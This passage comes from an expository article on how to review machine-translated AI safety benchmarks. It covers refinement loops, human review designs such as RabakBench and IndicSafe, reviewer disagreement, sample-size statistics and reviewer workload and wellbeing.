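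More context can also improve a first translation. In the fiction tests by Tan and colleagues, translating a whole document at once instead of one segment at a time raised GPT-5.2's score from 83.4 to 90.0. Four rounds of refining the document translation segment by segment never added more than 2.3 points. For eight of the nine models, the extra context helped more than the best round of this refinement. Most safety prompts are too short to benefit, but multi-turn conversations might.

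A large commercial test supports refinement, at least for one round. Nunziatini and Speroni (2026), in *AI Post-Editing in Production*, evaluated a system sold by their employer, the translation company Welocalize. They compared a language model that translated directly with the same model refining Google Translate's output. Both had the same style guides and access to example translations. Sixty professional translators judged the results in ten well-resourced languages without knowing which system had produced them. They ranked the refined translations first 57% of the time and the direct ones 41%.

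Errors still depended on the starting text. In another version of the system, some segments began as old translations of similar but not identical sentences. These made up 19% of the segments but accounted for 33% of the severe errors. Nunziatini and Speroni suggest that the model was more likely to preserve or amplify faults when the draft was unreliable. A safety prompt could have the same problem if its first draft is fluent but milder than the original.

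## What does human review add, and how much of it is enough?

Human reviewers can tell whether a translated insult still sounds like an insult, which automatic scores often miss. How much they need to read depends on the size of the dataset. If a language has only a few hundred prompts, a native speaker can read them all. In a larger dataset, a sample of about 1,000 texts gives a usable estimate of the error rate, but errors in the unread texts remain. Samples of 50 to 100 texts can expose a bad translator, but they are too small to show that a dataset is nearly free of errors. Reviewers also make mistakes, and some tone down harmful text.

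### Four ways to organise a review

| Study | How much reviewers read | What they decide | What happens to a faulty text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | All 440 harmful prompts in each language | Whether the meaning matches the English | The reviewer rewrites it |
| *IndicSafe* | 40 to 100 of the 500 prompts in each language | "OK" or "REPLACE" | The team retranslates or drops it |
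| Ning and colleagues | Every transcreated text, with a second reader for at least 10% | Whether the text has a problem, and how sure they are | The reviewer revises it and gives reasons |
| Azime and colleagues | The translated prompts and answers | Whether the language is sound and the safe or unsafe intent is unchanged | The team corrects it |

Reviewing a sample shows roughly how common errors are but fixes few of them. The reviewers for *IndicSafe* read 720 of 6,000 prompts and replaced 28. At the same rate, the other 5,280 would contain about 205 more that needed replacing, so the review would have fixed about one in eight of the faulty prompts.

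Hawkins and colleagues had good reason to check every prompt, because a faulty prompt affects the result of every model tested on it. They checked only a sample of the translated answers, arguing that a reader can usually tell from an imperfect translation whether a model complied. That is plausible for fluent answers in well-resourced languages, but less so for Igbo, where more than a quarter of the labels changed when Nawal and colleagues translated the answers into English.

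Ning and colleagues set the most detailed rules for human review. Reviewers had to be native or near-native speakers who understood the culture and safety testing. They received the machine translation with the model's estimate of its faults, and they rated their confidence in the final text from 0 to 5. Safety experts and cultural consultants helped check a random 5% of entries and every entry rated 3 or lower.

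The confidence rule sends doubtful cases to experts, but it doesn't help when a reviewer is confident and wrong. A reviewer who overlooks a softened threat has no reason to give a low confidence score. The model's estimate may also lead reviewers to focus on the faults it lists and pay less attention to those it omits.

A second reading of 10% of a dataset finds few additional errors. If 1,200 of 10,000 texts are faulty and each reader independently catches 80% of the faults, one reader leaves 240 faulty texts. A second reader who checks a tenth of the dataset finds about 19 of these, while one who checks everything finds 192. The partial second reading is more useful as a test of the first reader. If it keeps finding faults in texts that the first reader passed, the rest of the dataset needs a second reading. The ethics statement for LinguaSafe describes a stricter rule, with two annotations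 for every response and experts to settle disagreements, but this may refer to the safety labels rather than the translations.

Of the four, only Azime and colleagues explicitly ask reviewers whether a prompt has changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse. A single "OK" or "REPLACE" mark can't distinguish an awkward sentence from a wrong label. If reviewers separately recorded whether the prompt's intent had changed, their answers would give a label error rate with almost no extra work.

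### RabakBench: experts choose the examples

Reviewers can also help before the main translation begins. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents RabakBench, a safety dataset from Singapore. It starts with 1,341 texts in Singlish, an English-based creole that mixes in words from Malay, Tamil and the Chinese language Hokkien. The researchers used a vote among three language models to set the safety labels, then translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil and copied the labels to the translations.

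To show the translator model how to keep slang and rudeness, they first produced model translations of 20 Singlish sentences in each language. Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, a companion paper, explain that the sentences were balanced between harmful and benign. The published averages imply five reviewers per language, who worked in three rounds:

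1. Each reviewer saw three machine translations of a sentence and selected all the good ones. If none was good enough, the reviewer wrote a new one.
2. The reviewers chose up to two translations from a shortlist of the two most popular machine versions and any that people had written.
3. They chose the better of the two that remained.

| Language | Agreement, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Machine translations kept, out of 20 |
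|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 30.8% | 59.8% | 67.0% | 9 |
| Tamil | 46.9% | 53.4% | 60.0% | 9 |
| Malay | 25.1% | 39.4% | 54.5% | 2 |

Agreement here is the number of translations that both reviewers chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. Much of its rise over the three rounds would happen anyway as reviewers have fewer translations to choose from, though Ge and colleagues treat the rise as support for the procedure. Two people who pick at random between two translations agree half the time, so the final Malay figure is barely above chance. Reviewers may also split evenly between two good translations, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the chosen ones are bad.

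Reviewers kept two of the 20 machine translations in Malay. Chua and colleagues attribute most of the 18 rejections to spelling. Reviewers replaced standard Malay spellings with similar-sounding colloquial ones to match the casual tone of the Singlish. The rejections therefore don't imply that the 18 translations were wrong.

GPT-4o mini then translated all 1,341 texts. For each text, it received the most similar expert examples (15 for Chinese, 10 for Malay and all 20 for Tamil) and an instruction not to soften the tone. A new group of people rated 200 of its translations in each language, along with the 20 expert translations, on a scale from 1 to 5.

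The table compares their ratings with two automatic scores, each out of 100, which the researchers calculated on the 20 example sentences. "Direct similarity" compares the vectors of the original Singlish and its translation, and "return similarity" compares the original Singlish with the version translated back into Singlish.

| | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 5 | 2 | 2 |
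| Rating, expert translations | 4.07 | 4.08 | 3.30 |
| Rating, machine translations | 3.83 | 4.09 | 2.49 |
| Direct similarity, expert translations | 66.6 | 72.9 | 30.8 |
| Direct similarity, machine translations | 69.5 | 72.8 | 29.5 |
| Return similarity, machine translations | 77.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 |

The automatic scores alone would have been misleading. Direct similarity was 30.8 for the experts' Tamil translations and 72.9 for their Malay ones, so no single threshold would suit both languages. In Tamil, machine translations scored almost as high as the experts' translations, although the raters saw a clear difference.

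Similarity between the original Singlish and the back-translation was highest for Tamil, the language with the lowest human ratings. One likely reason is that the same model translated in both directions under the same instruction to be informal and rude. If it softened an insult in Tamil, it could have put the rudeness back when translating into Singlish.

In Tamil, the machine translations scored 0.81 points below the expert ones. There were only two Tamil raters, so one strict person could lower the average considerably, but strictness should lower the ratings of both sets. Ge and colleagues report that the Tamil output often had milder insults, polite forms or a flat tone, even where the meaning was right. Neither the 20 examples nor the instruction had prevented this.

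The Tamil texts kept their Singlish labels, so softening could explain some small differences in guard models' scores, such as gpt-oss-safeguard's drop in F1 from 81.7 in Singlish to 76.7 in Tamil. It can't explain why Amazon's Bedrock guardrail dropped from 66.5 to 0.6, because the guardrail also scored 0.6 in Chinese, where raters thought the translations were good. The 1-to-5 scale combined meaning and tone, so the ratings don't show how many labels were wrong.

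### When reviewers disagree about harm

The volunteers who chose RabakBench's examples may have softened some of them. Ge and colleagues say these volunteers came from public-sector organisations, and that their sensitivity to harmful content led them to impose "stricter moral constraints" on the translations they wrote. Some volunteers may also have missed toxic slang they didn't know. The researchers therefore recruited university students, who were more comfortable with such language, for the final ratings. The students didn't always agree with the volunteers' choices. A softened example is a bigger problem than a softened translation of one prompt, because the translator model may imitate the example many times.

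Reviewers can also agree on what a text means and still disagree about how harmful it is. Chua and colleagues criticise guard models for treating a Singlish phrase about jumping onto the metro track as a serious sign of self-harm, when local people recognise it as a common expression of frustration. But their own labelling instructions use a sentence with this phrase as an example of the milder self-harm level. A literal Tamil translation would sound even more like a real plan, so reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether it was correct.

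It therefore helps to ask separately whether the translation preserves the original request and how harmful that request is. If reviewers disagree only about harm, retranslating the text won't resolve the disagreement.

Even trained reviewers with written guidelines sometimes disagree. For *IndicSafe*, annotators labelled models' answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Their agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o agreed with them almost as well, averaging 0.64 and ranging from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts.

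Azime and colleagues report much higher agreement on the English prompts in their dataset. All three annotators gave the same safe or unsafe label to between 96% and 100% of the prompts, depending on the language team. However, the researchers calculated these figures after asking teams with low agreement to review their labels, without telling them which ones were in dispute. The Wolof team ended up agreeing on every prompt, even when choosing among ten harm categories, which would be remarkable for three people working independently. The prompts were also easier to label than most, because the model that wrote them had instructions to make the safe ones benign and the unsafe ones "highly dangerous".

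High agreement after discussion or revision shows that a team has settled on a common standard. Researchers need the labels from before those steps to measure how ambiguous the texts are.

### What a sample can show

A clean sample is weaker evidence than it seems. If a share *p* of all translations is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no errors is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

| True error rate | No errors in 50 texts | No errors in 100 texts | No errors in 300 texts |
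|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 3% | 22% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 6% | 5% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 12% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At an error rate of 3%, more than one in five samples of 50 would show no errors. A sample of 100 with no errors is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. That upper limit rises to about 6% for a sample of 50 and about 7% for a sample of 40, the number of prompts that the reviewers for *IndicSafe* read in each of Nepali and Urdu.

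It takes a larger sample to estimate an error rate than to notice that there is a problem. For a margin of *m* on either side, the required number is about:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

Estimating a rate near 12% to within 2 percentage points requires reviewing about 1,000 texts. A margin of 1 point requires about 4,000, and a margin of 5 points requires about 160. Each language needs its own sample.

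In a small dataset, a sample this precise saves little work. For a set of 440 prompts, like the one Hawkins and colleagues used, correcting for the dataset's size reduces the required sample from 1,000 texts to about 310, or 70% of the prompts. A reviewer who has read that many to measure the errors might as well read the rest and fix all the errors. For 10,000 prompts, the required sample is about 920.

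These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who misses a quarter of them will report a true rate of 12% as 9%, and a larger sample won't correct this. A team can estimate the share missed by planting known errors in the sample and counting how many the reviewer finds.

A random sample can also miss rare but serious errors. If 10 of 10,000 prompts have lost a "not" in translation, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one of them. A team worried about negation would do better to search the English prompts for words like "not" and "without" and have someone check all of those translations.

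### The work of reviewing 10,000 Bengali prompts

An estimate-and-refine loop saves reviewers a lot of rewriting but not much reading. At the error rates Ning and colleagues reported, 71% before their loop and 12% after it, the number of texts to correct in a set of 10,000 Bengali prompts would fall from 7,100 to 1,200. This assumes that the 12% describes texts that people had not yet corrected. Reviewers would still have to read all 10,000 to find the errors.

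Suppose a reviewer takes half a minute to compare a translated prompt with its source, takes another two minutes to correct it if it is faulty, and catches every error in the texts they read. These assumptions are only illustrative.

| What the reviewer reads | Texts read | Corrections | Hours | Faulty texts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, plain translation | 10,000 | 7,100 | 320 | 0 |
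| Everything, after the loop | 10,000 | 1,200 | 123 | 0 |
| 2,000 flagged texts with 90% of the errors | 2,000 | 1,080 | 53 | 120 |
| 2,000 flagged texts with 50% of the errors | 2,000 | 600 | 37 | 600 |

The loop cuts corrections by 83% but total time by only 61%, from eight working weeks to about three. Reading takes up two thirds of the remaining time. To save more time, the team needs a way to point the reviewer to the texts that are probably wrong.

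The model that estimated quality inside the loop is a poor choice for selecting which texts a reviewer reads, because it has probably already missed many of the remaining errors. A different model might flag some of them, but the team would need to test it on a random sample that people have read in full. If it finds only half of the errors, 600 faulty prompts, or 6% of the dataset, will remain however carefully the reviewer reads the flagged texts.

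Having people read every text, as Ning and colleagues did, is the safer choice until a team knows how many errors its estimator misses.

### Finding reviewers and limiting the strain

A reviewer needs to know both languages, current slang and the local laws and customs that determine what counts as harmful. Such people are hard to find even for languages with millions of speakers. RabakBench had only two final raters each for Malay and Tamil, both official languages of Singapore. IndicSafe had 18 native speakers and reviewers for 12 languages, too few for every language to have its own translator and separate reviewer. Ning and colleagues say LinguaSafe covers only 12 languages partly because staff for review and annotation were limited.

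Azime and colleagues recruited a fuller team, with three annotators and a coordinator for each of ten languages. They recruited through an African AI community and favoured people with experience in linguistics, annotation or translation. Annotators completed trial tasks before they started and earned more than the average daily wage in their countries.

Reviewing can also be distressing, because a reviewer may read hundreds of threats, slurs and descriptions of abuse. Azime and colleagues offered safety training, extra time, breaks and access to support. Ning and colleagues provided mental health resources and regular check-ins. RabakBench and *IndicSafe* let people opt out of tasks, and *IndicSafe* also limited workloads. Refinement loops reduce the number of corrections more than they reduce this distress, because reviewers still have to read the harmful texts.

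Letting reviewers opt out protects them, but it could weaken the review if they skip the most harmful texts, which are also the ones a translator model is most likely to refuse or soften. A team can record each skipped text and pass it to a willing reviewer, so that it doesn't count as approved.

Some judge models fail too often on unsafe content to spare people from reading it. When Azime and colleagues tested judges on models' answers to unsafe prompts in African languages, 71% of Claude Fable 5's judgments failed or were blocked. The rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash was 36%, compared with 5% when the same kind of prompts were in English. The problem depends on the model, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.1% in either case. If a team has few reviewers in a language and its judge fails mainly on harmful texts in that language, those reviewers still have to read the most harmful ones.
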